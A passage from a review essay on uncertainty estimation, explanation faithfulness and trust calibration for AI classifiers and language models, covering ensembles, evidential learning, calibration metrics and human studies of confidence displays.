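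Tomsett and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived and overly simplified", but offer it as an illustration that applies to other fields. A radiologist, for example, could use explanations to check whether a model's reasons match medical knowledge, and epistemic uncertainty to spot patients unlike those in the training data. In both fields, the argument holds only if the uncertainty estimate still works on unfamiliar inputs, the explanation reflects what the model did, and a person in a hurry can use both.

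### Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

The proposal depends on the uncertainty estimate staying reliable under the shift that makes the classifier fail. Tomsett and colleagues accept that this is unsolved. They write that every method they review has problems, that the estimates depend on their underlying approximations and prior assumptions, and that it is hard even to define a test of whether an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is valid.

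Later results justify the caution. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five networks on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then tested them on a mixture that was one-fifth photographs of house numbers. Epistemic uncertainty, measured by how much the networks disagreed, was not systematically higher for the house numbers. Total uncertainty tended to be higher, but so many animal and vehicle photographs had equally high values that rejecting the uncertain images would have discarded many good answers. When networks are all confidently wrong in the same way, they do not disagree, so measuring disagreement gives no warning. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a system should separately estimate how likely an input is to belong to its domain.

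How much warning a user gets can also depend on the type of model. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compares object detectors on ordinary photographs and other kinds of image, including tattoos. On the tattoos, Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by about 76% and its uncertainty nearly doubled. Another detector, RT-DETRx, lost about 69% of its accuracy, but its uncertainty barely changed. An analyst switching between partners' services would have no way of knowing whether a detector's uncertainty would rise when its accuracy fell.

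*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for models that label every pixel of an image. Heavy noise and blur cut a standard accuracy score from 0.764 to 0.186, a fall of 75%. The score for how well uncertainty separated wrong pixels from right ones fell only from 0.765 to 0.655, which the paper gives as 14%. That percentage understates the loss, because a useless signal would score 0.5. The advantage over chance fell from 0.265 to 0.155, or by about 42%. The signal was still somewhat useful, but with most pixels wrong, it could not efficiently pick out the right ones.

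Better methods may make uncertainty estimates more reliable. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) make the model's prior assumptions depend on the new inputs as well as the training data. Uncertainty then rises for inputs far from the training data, and the estimates improved substantially in their tests.

A harder problem for the vehicle example is that the same flaw can damage both cues. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often the background matched the bird. They then tested a detector of unfamiliar images on scenes of land and water without birds. The detector was set to accept 95% of ordinary bird pictures. It wrongly accepted about 60% of the empty scenes when the training backgrounds were unrelated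 to the bird, and about 74% when they matched the bird 90% of the time, although results varied widely between runs. The effect was clearer for unrelated images such as house numbers, where the average share wrongly accepted across three image sets rose from 19% to 51%.

Ming and colleagues also tried a detector that measures how far an image is from the training data in the network's internal features. With a 70% match in training, it wrongly accepted under 1% of the unrelated images, compared with 48% for a detector that used the classifier's ordinary confidence. For the scenes without birds, it did only slightly better, wrongly accepting 69% compared with 75%.

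Tomsett and colleagues' new camouflage pattern is therefore a favourable case, because the classifier uses camouflage to identify vehicles and the camouflage is what changed. A new type of vehicle painted in an old pattern would be more like the empty lake, and the classifier might well classify it with high confidence.

### Faithful explanations

Tomsett and colleagues also acknowledge problems with explanations. Much of the research on neural networks has produced *post hoc* explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has given its output. They note that these explanations are difficult to validate and that some fail basic sanity checks. Some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions should rely only on models whose structure people can read directly. That would rule out the neural networks that the coalition needs for images and audio, so Tomsett and colleagues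 hope that research will produce networks that are easier to interpret from the start.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) came close to testing the camouflage case. They trained some image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, then judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to deploy. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible irrelevant signals but did not warn the other.

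None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned. Among those who had, only *concept activation* helped, and only when the signal was visible. This technique measures how much a model relies on a concept that somebody has specified in advance. Highlighting the influential parts of the image, as in the vehicle example, helped neither group. In separate tests without people, highlighting methods could also suggest that a model relied on an irrelevant signal when it did not.

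The analyst in the example has the advantage of knowing that camouflage doesn't indicate vehicle type, but nobody has told them to suspect the classifier of using it, so they probably fall somewhere between the two groups. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for how well any type of explanation can reveal an unknown irrelevant signal, and concludes more optimistically that some post hoc methods may succeed. Even if an explanation scored well, the analyst would still have to notice the signal.

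### People in a hurry

Tomsett and colleagues concede that people reason badly with probabilities, that explanations can make them too trusting, and that nobody had established whether showing uncertainty alongside explanations improves calibration. They suggest that frequencies ("8 times out of 10") may be easier to use than probabilities. They also say that mental workload influences automation bias, which is a difficulty for their proposal because it gives busy users both explanations and uncertainty estimates to read.

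People seem to over-rely on explained advice more when they are under time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. When a recommendation and explanation appeared before people answered, over-reliance was 41% without on-screen timers and 59% with them, while time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41 seconds. Showing the advice only after people had given a first answer kept over-reliance under time pressure to 44%, but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

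Among people under time pressure, accuracy was 74% for those who saw the AI's advice first, compared with 51% for those without AI. A commander might reasonably accept some over-reliance for that improvement, provided that the errors were not catastrophic.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) found that haste could eliminate the benefit of explanations. Its 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Written explanations from ChatGPT made people better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, but this improvement disappeared when a bonus depended on answering within 30 seconds and people rushed, taking about 20 seconds on average. The explanations were also not faithful, because ChatGPT was justifying another model's labels and could have argued for either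 one.

Neither experiment displayed uncertainty, so neither tests the full proposal. A small study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) gives some idea of what uncertainty scores can do for experts. Five medical experts classified blood cells while seeing a model's predictions and uncertainty scores. Together they saw 30 wrong predictions and agreed with 12. Half of those wrong predictions had low uncertainty, so their scores gave the experts no reason to doubt them.

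The same study also explained the causes of the uncertainty, an approach Tomsett and colleagues had called underexplored. They thought it might help a decision maker to know whether an input has a feature the model has never seen or a new combination of familiar ones. The evidence so far is limited. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people had similar confidence and rated their reliance similarly whether they got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so they apparently took in the certainty level even without an explanation. Self-rated reliance cannot show whether they followed the right advice.

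### Systems that people can tell things

Tomsett and colleagues see explanations and uncertainty as half of the communication between a person and a system. Their long-term aim is a system that is also *tellable*, meaning that a person can give it new knowledge in ordinary human terms. The analyst who notices the camouflage problem could then tell the system that camouflage does not identify a vehicle, rather than just privately discounting the classifier, and the next analyst would benefit.

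Braines, Cerutti and colleagues (2020), in *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams*, built a prototype that shows a modest version of this. A user connects a nightclub camera to a classifier that recognizes human activities. The classifier was trained on a general collection of videos, and it keeps reporting "shotput" and "hammer throw". The user marks these as normal for this camera, and downstream software then ignores them. This avoids retraining the classifier, which would take too long. The user can also define new events from simple ones, such as a possible bomb when an explosion and a siren occur close together in time and place.

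Letting people tell a system things raises the question of how far the system should trust them, because people can be wrong. Someone throwing a heavy object in the nightclub might also be labelled "shotput", and the software would now ignore it. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a tellable system could assess its human partner's knowledge and biases, calibrate its trust in that person, and adapt its communication to allow for their weaknesses. They call building such a system a key open problem. Braines and colleagues also had no results with users, but they planned a large online experiment with simple tasks and a smaller exercise with intelligence analysts. *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (2020) describes another tool from the same line of research, for studying how people calibrate their trust in a coalition partner's AI service.

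## How a model estimates its own uncertainty and explains its outputs

Tomsett and colleagues' proposal needs an uncertainty estimate that rises when a model is likely to fail, and an explanation that reflects what the model did. Researchers can test much of this without users, by comparing uncertainty estimates with the truth or by tampering with a model to see whether its explanations change. These tests suggest that uncertainty scores often rank cases roughly correctly, but that their numerical values seldom mean what a user would assume.

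### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from ambiguity in the case, while *epistemic uncertainty* comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. An image classifier should report high aleatoric uncertainty for a picture that resembles its training images but has no feature that separates two classes, and high epistemic uncertainty for a noisy image or an unknown kind of object. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Tomsett and colleagues note that people already seem to distinguish the two in speech, using "sure" and "confident" for epistemic uncertainty and "chance" and "probability" for aleatoric.

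The distinction is not clear-cut, because researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) discusses a case that amounts to a coin with either two heads or two tails, where the model can't tell which. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the models that still fit the data. By that definition it is at its maximum here, because one model always predicts heads and the other always predicts tails. Others define it by how many models still fit, which makes it close to zero because only two are left. A display of epistemic uncertainty could therefore show a high or low value for the same coin, depending on the definition used.

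The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even less clear for chatbots. If a user asks a vague question, the ambiguity is aleatoric when the chatbot has to answer immediately, but reducible when it can ask what the user meant. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many more than two concepts.

### Bayesian networks and ensembles

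An ordinary neural network has one set of weights and gives one probability for each class. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over possible weights, so many slightly different networks remain plausible after training. Calculating this distribution exactly is impractical for large networks, so researchers approximate it by sampling. One shortcut, *Monte Carlo dropout*, runs a single network several times with random parts switched off. To build a *deep ensemble*, which is simpler still, developers train several networks from different random starting points and treat the differences between their predictions as epistemic uncertainty.

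A common formula splits the total uncertainty of M networks into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction of network m, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and H is entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split). The remainder, I, measures how much the networks disagree. If ten networks all give class 1 a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If five are certain of class 1 and five are certain of class 2, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

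Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two estimates ranked inputs very similarly, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) adds that the standard methods leave out bias, the error that the networks share, which is as central to epistemic uncertainty as the spread between them. For example, a model too simple for its task can make the same error each time its developers retrain it.

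Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) test these estimates most directly in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets but generated the values to predict from known random processes, so they could calculate how uncertain each model should be about each input. Across 17 methods, the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. For aleatoric uncertainty, the range was higher, from 0.42 to 0.86. True epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were correlated in these tasks, so some of the overlap that earlier researchers criticized may be real. All the tasks involved predicting a number, and classifiers might behave differently.

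Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on chemical measurements of white wine and checked whether epistemic uncertainty rose for red wine. Most methods detected the red wines easily, but so did a simple measure of distance from the training data. They then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The two methods that had tracked true uncertainty best now did little better than chance, and the ensemble did best but was only moderately successful. A separate classifier trained on both kinds of wine could still tell them apart very well. A vendor's claim that a model "detects unfamiliar inputs" therefore means little without a description of those inputs.

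### Evidential learning

Ensembles and Bayesian networks take a lot of computation to run because they need several predictions for each input. *Evidential deep learning* needs only one. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced a version for classifiers that Tomsett and colleagues, who include Kaplan, call promising.

For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, which is zero or more. Then

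$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S},$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the probability of class k and u is the epistemic uncertainty. These are Kaplan and colleagues' counting formulas with one change: the network produces the evidence itself, whereas a count would come from similar training examples. The α values define a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates.

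With two classes, the formulas give:

| Evidence for classes 1 and 2 | α values | S | Probability of class 1 | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 10 and 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 18 and 0 | 19 and 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

As with Kaplan and colleagues' counts, a single percentage would hide the difference between the first two inputs. If the model is well calibrated, it will be right half the time on both, so u is useful there mainly for judging whether a person could do better. But u is the same for the first and third inputs, even though the model is right half the time on the first and 95% of the time on the third. A user who sees only u therefore can't tell which answer to accept.

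The formulas come from *subjective logic*, which expresses an opinion as a belief in each class, $b_k = e_k/S$, plus the uncertainty u, all adding up to one. To turn an opinion into probabilities, it shares out u according to a base rate $a_k$, the probability of each class before seeing any evidence. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) gives the rule as

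$$p_k = b_k + a_k u.$$

For the third input in the table, with equal base rates, this is 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. A single percentage also hides how much of the probability comes from the base rate. If 90% of the vehicles in an area are trucks and the model has no evidence about a particular vehicle, the probability of "truck" is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A user who sees "truck, 90%" can't tell that the picture contributed nothing. Subjective logic can also combine evidence from sources that deserve different levels of trust, which is partly why it appeals to Tomsett and colleagues for coalition work.

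To train the network, Sensoy and colleagues minimize the following loss for each example, where $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

The first term of the loss penalizes wrong predictions and the second penalizes a wide distribution. The loss also includes a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes, phased in over the first ten passes through the data, so that the evidence shrinks towards zero when the network can't classify an example.

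The early results were encouraging. When the researchers rotated a handwritten 1, an ordinary network classified it as a 2 with high probability between 60 and 100 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply at about 50 degrees. They also trained networks on five kinds of animals and vehicles and tested them on five other kinds, so every answer was wrong. The evidential network was much less confident than the ensembles, dropout networks and Bayesian networks. It lost little accuracy on familiar images.

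### Why u is not a measure of experience

Later work has been much more critical of evidential learning. One problem is that training favours more evidence even if the network has seen hardly any similar examples, and only the added penalty counteracts this. Suppose an input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, and the network gives both the same evidence. The squared error is 0.5 however much evidence it gives, and the second term of the loss adds 0.5/(S + 1). The loss is therefore 0.67 with no evidence (S = 2), 0.52 with evidence of 9 for each class (S = 20), and 0.50 with evidence of 99 for each (S = 200).

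Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). Without a penalty, a flexible network can minimize losses of this type by assigning no uncertainty to its predicted probabilities. With a penalty, the penalty's strength sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training data, and nothing guarantees that the budget is right. To check this in a simulation, they drew 100 training sets, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured how much the predictions varied. The spread that evidential networks reported differed substantially from this measured variation, especially in regions with no training data.

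*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) derives what several popular versions of the method converge to. On familiar inputs, S tends towards K + 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With two classes, λ = 0.1 gives S = 12 and u = 0.17, and λ = 0.01 gives S = 102 and u = 0.02. This result doesn't depend on the number of training examples, although epistemic uncertainty is supposed to shrink as examples accumulate. In the paper's experiments, accuracy rose with more training data while the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error version also converges to a fixed target, but without such a simple formula.

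Defenders reply that the scores can still be useful. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the theoretical criticism but uses evidential learning as a practical proxy for uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues agree that many tasks need only a ranking, such as which of two images is more likely to be unfamiliar. Shen and colleagues likewise recommend treating the methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. But in the first of Wizgall and colleagues' wine tests, the evidential network came last of 17 methods at this and did no better than chance.

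An evidential score might therefore justify a trust cue such as a "check this one" flag, if someone has tested the score on the inputs in question. It does not justify showing u = 0.1 as though that number measured how much data the model was trained on. Comparing scores across services is even less justified, because two coalition partners could train on the same images, choose different penalties and show an analyst very different uncertainties.

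Shen and colleagues' remedy is to train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network's uncertainty behaved as it should, and it was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images. It still gives a fast single prediction, but the developer has to train all the other networks first, which brings back much of the computation that evidential learning was meant to avoid.

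### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of model calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, defines it by sorting N predictions into bins according to confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
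|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.07. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the last, and ECE counts both as errors.

Confidence can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, so researchers also report *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC is closely related to sensitivity, d′. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of 1, and an AUROC of 0.70 to a d′ of about 0.74. This d′ is the upper limit for someone who has only the confidence score to judge by, and real users may not come close to it.

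Hoarau points out that ECE also can't detect bad epistemic estimates. For example, a model might make 200 predictions, all with 70% confidence. In 100 of them the networks of an ensemble agree, and 80 are right. In the other 100 they disagree, and 60 are right. The overall accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is zero, but a user would benefit from knowing which group a prediction belongs to. Hoarau calls a model *epistemically calibrated* if this cannot happen, and proves that the spread of such a model's predictions adds no information about the outcome beyond their average.

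This limits Tomsett and colleagues' proposal. If a display already shows a probability, adding epistemic uncertainty can help users pick out wrong answers only where the probability is inaccurate. That is likely for unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones they worry about. On familiar inputs, epistemic uncertainty would mainly help by suggesting when a person might know better than the model.

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of answers, such as "truck or tank", instead of a single score. It guarantees that a chosen share of the sets will contain the right answer, provided that new cases resemble those used to set it up. However, *probly* (2026) notes that it offers no clear way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A large set might mean that the picture is ambiguous or that the model has never seen anything like it.

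### Confidence in language models

A language model's uncertainty is harder to measure than a classifier's because a language model can express one answer in many ways, instead of choosing from a fixed list. There are three main approaches.

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities that the model assigns to each word or part of a word as it writes. Obtaining them takes almost no extra computation, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that they depend on the answer's length and mix up uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of only 0.35, even if the answer is obviously right. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing.

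**Self-stated confidence** is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, the model sees its earlier answer and chooses one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A related method, *P(True)*, measures the probability of the token for "true" when the model is asked whether the answer is true.

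**Agreement** is how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. For free text, *semantic entropy* groups answers that mean the same thing before measuring how much they vary. If eight out of ten answers amount to "Canberra" and two to "Sydney", the entropy is 0.72 bits, regardless of how the answers were worded. The drawback is that generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much computation.

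No method is best in every case. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence predicted which answers were right very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement with three further answers predicted this less well, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few questions could have changed these figures a lot. When the researchers reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, the stated confidence for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

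Agreement between sampled answers did better in other tests. On one dataset in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70, sequence probability 0.68 and self-stated confidence 0.58. On another, semantic entropy scored 0.46, worse than guessing, and self-stated confidence was little better at 0.55. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that semantic methods based on repeated sampling did best for models that handle images as well as text, while self-stated confidence stayed near chance. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports that semantic entropy and P(True) generally beat token-level measures for models that process audio, but that the ranking was less stable on tests of trustworthiness.

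Model size may explain some of the variation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Extra training can improve calibration. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training reduced the expected calibration error of a score based on repeated answers from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in training, and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other kinds. The trained model was still about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as the untrained one had been on familiar ones.

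Agreement among repeated answers has the same flaw as an ensemble of similar networks, because a model that has learned a mistake will repeat it. In Meyer and colleagues' test, all the repeated answers supported the original answer in six of the 17 cases where it was wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied this on a much larger scale, using 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate course, who put each question to a model in the GPT-4.1 family 50 times. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

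The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 on the same questions and agreed with itself less often, so its agreement was a better guide to whether it was right. When Ding shuffled the answer options, some of the consistency turned out to come from the model favouring particular positions in the list. GPT-4.1 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the 48% is out of date, but an exploratory check on three newer Claude models found similar overconfidence. GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so if a user asks a second chatbot to check the first and it agrees, that may be weaker evidence than it seems.

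A model can also signal uncertainty by declining to answer, but its accuracy over all questions doesn't distinguish declined questions from wrong answers. Suppose two models each get 60 out of 100 questions right. The first gets 24 of the rest wrong and declines 16, while the second gets two wrong and declines 38. The first model is right 71% of the time when it answers, compared with 97% for the second, so the second model's answers deserve a lot more trust.

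### Whether explanations are faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the output. Most explanations of neural networks are *feature attributions*, which score each part of the input by its influence. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the effects. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel as the image changes from blank to complete. SHAP uses *Shapley values* from game theory, which average the difference a feature makes over every possible order of adding the features.

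In an invented example, a classifier gives "tank" a probability of 0.50 with no information, 0.60 from the vehicle's shape alone, 0.80 from its camouflage alone and 0.95 from both. Camouflage adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.325. The value for shape is 0.125. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.45. The person who runs the method chooses what counts as "no information", and a different choice would give different scores.

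When the features are pixels, the result is a *saliency map*, a picture with the influential regions highlighted. One test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and others, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, which destroys everything it has learned. A faithful map should then change completely, but some methods produced maps that looked much the same, apparently because they were picking out edges in the image. Such a map can look very convincing, because a person would expect a tank classifier to rely on the edges of a tank. Failing this test nearly rules out a map as a faithful explanation, though passing it doesn't prove that the map is faithful.

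One way around the problem is to use a model whose explanation is the computation itself. A user can follow every step of a short decision tree or a points-based score. This is harder with images, because nobody can write down useful features by hand. The network in *This Looks Like That* (2019), one of the hybrids that Tomsett and colleagues mention, compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images and adds up the similarities to classify it. The comparisons are a faithful explanation of its answer, but users can still misread them, because the network may score two parts as similar when a person would not.

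Explanations are themselves uncertain, but displays rarely show this. LIME changes the input at random, so running it twice on the same image can highlight different regions. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues knew of only one study of this problem, in which Merrick and Taly calculated the variance of Shapley values. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) lists several more methods that take uncertainty into account, including Uncertainty DeepSHAP and Bayesian Local Explanations. It notes that explanations that don't account for uncertainty can often be inconsistent.

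Other methods explain the uncertainty itself. CLUE, also on Newen and colleagues' list, looks for a small change to the input that would make the model more certain, such as closing a gap in a handwritten digit. Unsupervised DeepView draws a map of a whole dataset, with dark areas where the model is certain and light ones where it is not, and shows example images beside it. It also counts an image as uncertain if a small manipulation could fool the model. That is useful to someone worried about attacks, but a light area can then mean either that the model is unsure about the images there or that it is vulnerable to manipulated versions of them.

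Newen and colleagues complain that computer scientists often claim people can interpret their explanations without testing the claim, or test it on very few people. The paper's own table marks LIME and integrated gradients as usable by non-experts and SHAP as not. Benchmark scores could not confirm those ratings, or show whether a soldier or a radiologist who looks at the highlighted pixels will accept more of the model's correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones.

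## Simulator experiments: constant displays and timely warnings

An early test of a trust cue on users took place in a flight simulator, and later work on confidence displays often cites it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on an aircraft. Pilots have trouble checking such advice themselves. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain that ice affects an aircraft's performance and control in ways that are difficult to sense, and that the sensors then in use mainly detected the ice, not its effect on the aircraft.

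### Pilots and an icing aid

Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other 15 had a continually updated display of its confidence. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the overall reliability as 70% and says the display showed the aid's confidence in the current encounter and the previous four.

The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, so they paid attention to evidence that automation bias leads people to disregard. According to Price, the pilots without the display made about twice as many errors and were more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy.

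The display combined current confidence with recent history, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The confidence information was also good. McGuirl and Sarter defined it as the system's accurate prediction of its own accuracy, which many neural networks cannot supply.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the display distracted pilots either. They also had to watch for an equipment failure that happened once per session, and all of them missed it every time. McGuirl and Sarter took this to mean that the display added no burden. Price objects that a test everyone fails can't reveal a difference between the groups.

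### Later tests of confidence displays

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss found that people follow displayed confidence closely, even when it misleads them. Forty-one students saw simulated radar images for one second each. On most trials, an aid then reported an enemy target with 75%, 50% or 25% confidence, and those figures matched how often a target was present. With clear images, students reported a target on an average of 18.4, 12.5 and 8.2 out of 24 trials at the three confidence levels, respectively. When there was no target, they still reported one 63% of the time at the highest confidence, compared with 26% at the lowest.

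Some of those false alarms came from a sensible policy, since leaning towards "target" when targets are common yields more correct answers. However, judging by the averages, the students were right on about 67% of the clear images when they had the aid. Someone who never looked at the images could have done as well by answering "target" at 75%, "no target" at 25% and guessing at 50%. The students should have been able to do at least slightly better by combining the aid's confidence with what they saw.

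The aid's label also changed the students' behaviour. The researchers told some students that their aid was highly advanced and others that theirs was obsolete. With poor images and 75% confidence, students reported a target on 20.3 out of 24 trials with the "advanced" aid and 17.8 with the "obsolete" one, although targets were equally common with both.

Price found that a confidence display can appear to work even though it may have no effect. One hundred people aged 18 to 27 chose prescription drug plans with help from an aid, with 45 seconds for each question. Eighty of them saw the aid's confidence as a number, a pie chart, a verbal category or a cartoon face, and 20 saw no confidence information. In one block of questions, the aid's confidence matched its reliability. Among people who saw a display, readiness to accept a suggestion, measured on a four-point scale, rose from 2.10 when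 the aid's confidence was 25% to 2.62 when it was 50%. It also rose among those who saw no display, from 2.19 to 2.49.

People in both groups could examine the plans, so they probably noticed some of the bad suggestions for themselves. Without the 20 people who had no display, the results from the other 80 would have looked like good evidence for showing confidence. Price therefore recommends testing a display against a control group before building it into a product.

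### Warnings that depend on what people do

Okamura and Yamada proposed monitoring people's choices and showing a *trust calibration cue*, a short warning, only when those choices suggest over-trust or under-trust. They argue that miscalibrated trust can sustain itself. For example, someone who distrusts an automatic system and never uses it won't find out that it has improved.

Their definitions use three probabilities:

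- $P_{auto}$ is the probability that the agent will succeed at the task.
- $P_{trust}$ is the user's estimate of $P_{auto}$.
- $P_{man}$ is the probability that the user will succeed by doing the task manually, and $\hat P_{man}$ is the user's own estimate of it.

They then define

$$\text{over-trust:}\quad P_{trust} > \hat P_{man} \ \text{ and } \ P_{man} > P_{auto},$$

$$\text{under-trust:}\quad P_{trust} < \hat P_{man} \ \text{ and } \ P_{man} < P_{auto}.$$

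Nobody can observe $P_{trust}$ directly, but users' choices give some evidence of it. If a user hands the task to the agent, Okamura and Yamada infer that the user thinks the agent has the better chance of succeeding. Over-trust then means using the agent when the user would do better without it.

This differs from the usual definition, which ignores the person's own skill. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time and two people would each succeed 80% of the time. The first puts the agent's chances at 70% and their own at 80%. This person overrates the agent but works manually, so no warning appears. The second correctly puts the agent's chances at 50% but their own at only 40%. This person uses the agent and gets a warning for over-trust, although their mistake is underrating themselves.

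People also use automation to save time or effort. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying $P_{man}$ by a factor γ to allow for this. If a driver would succeed 80% of the time but wants to do something else, a γ of 0.7 lowers the figure to 0.56, and a car with a $P_{auto}$ of 0.6 would no longer trigger a warning. It is hard to decide how much safety a driver may trade for convenience.

### The drone experiment

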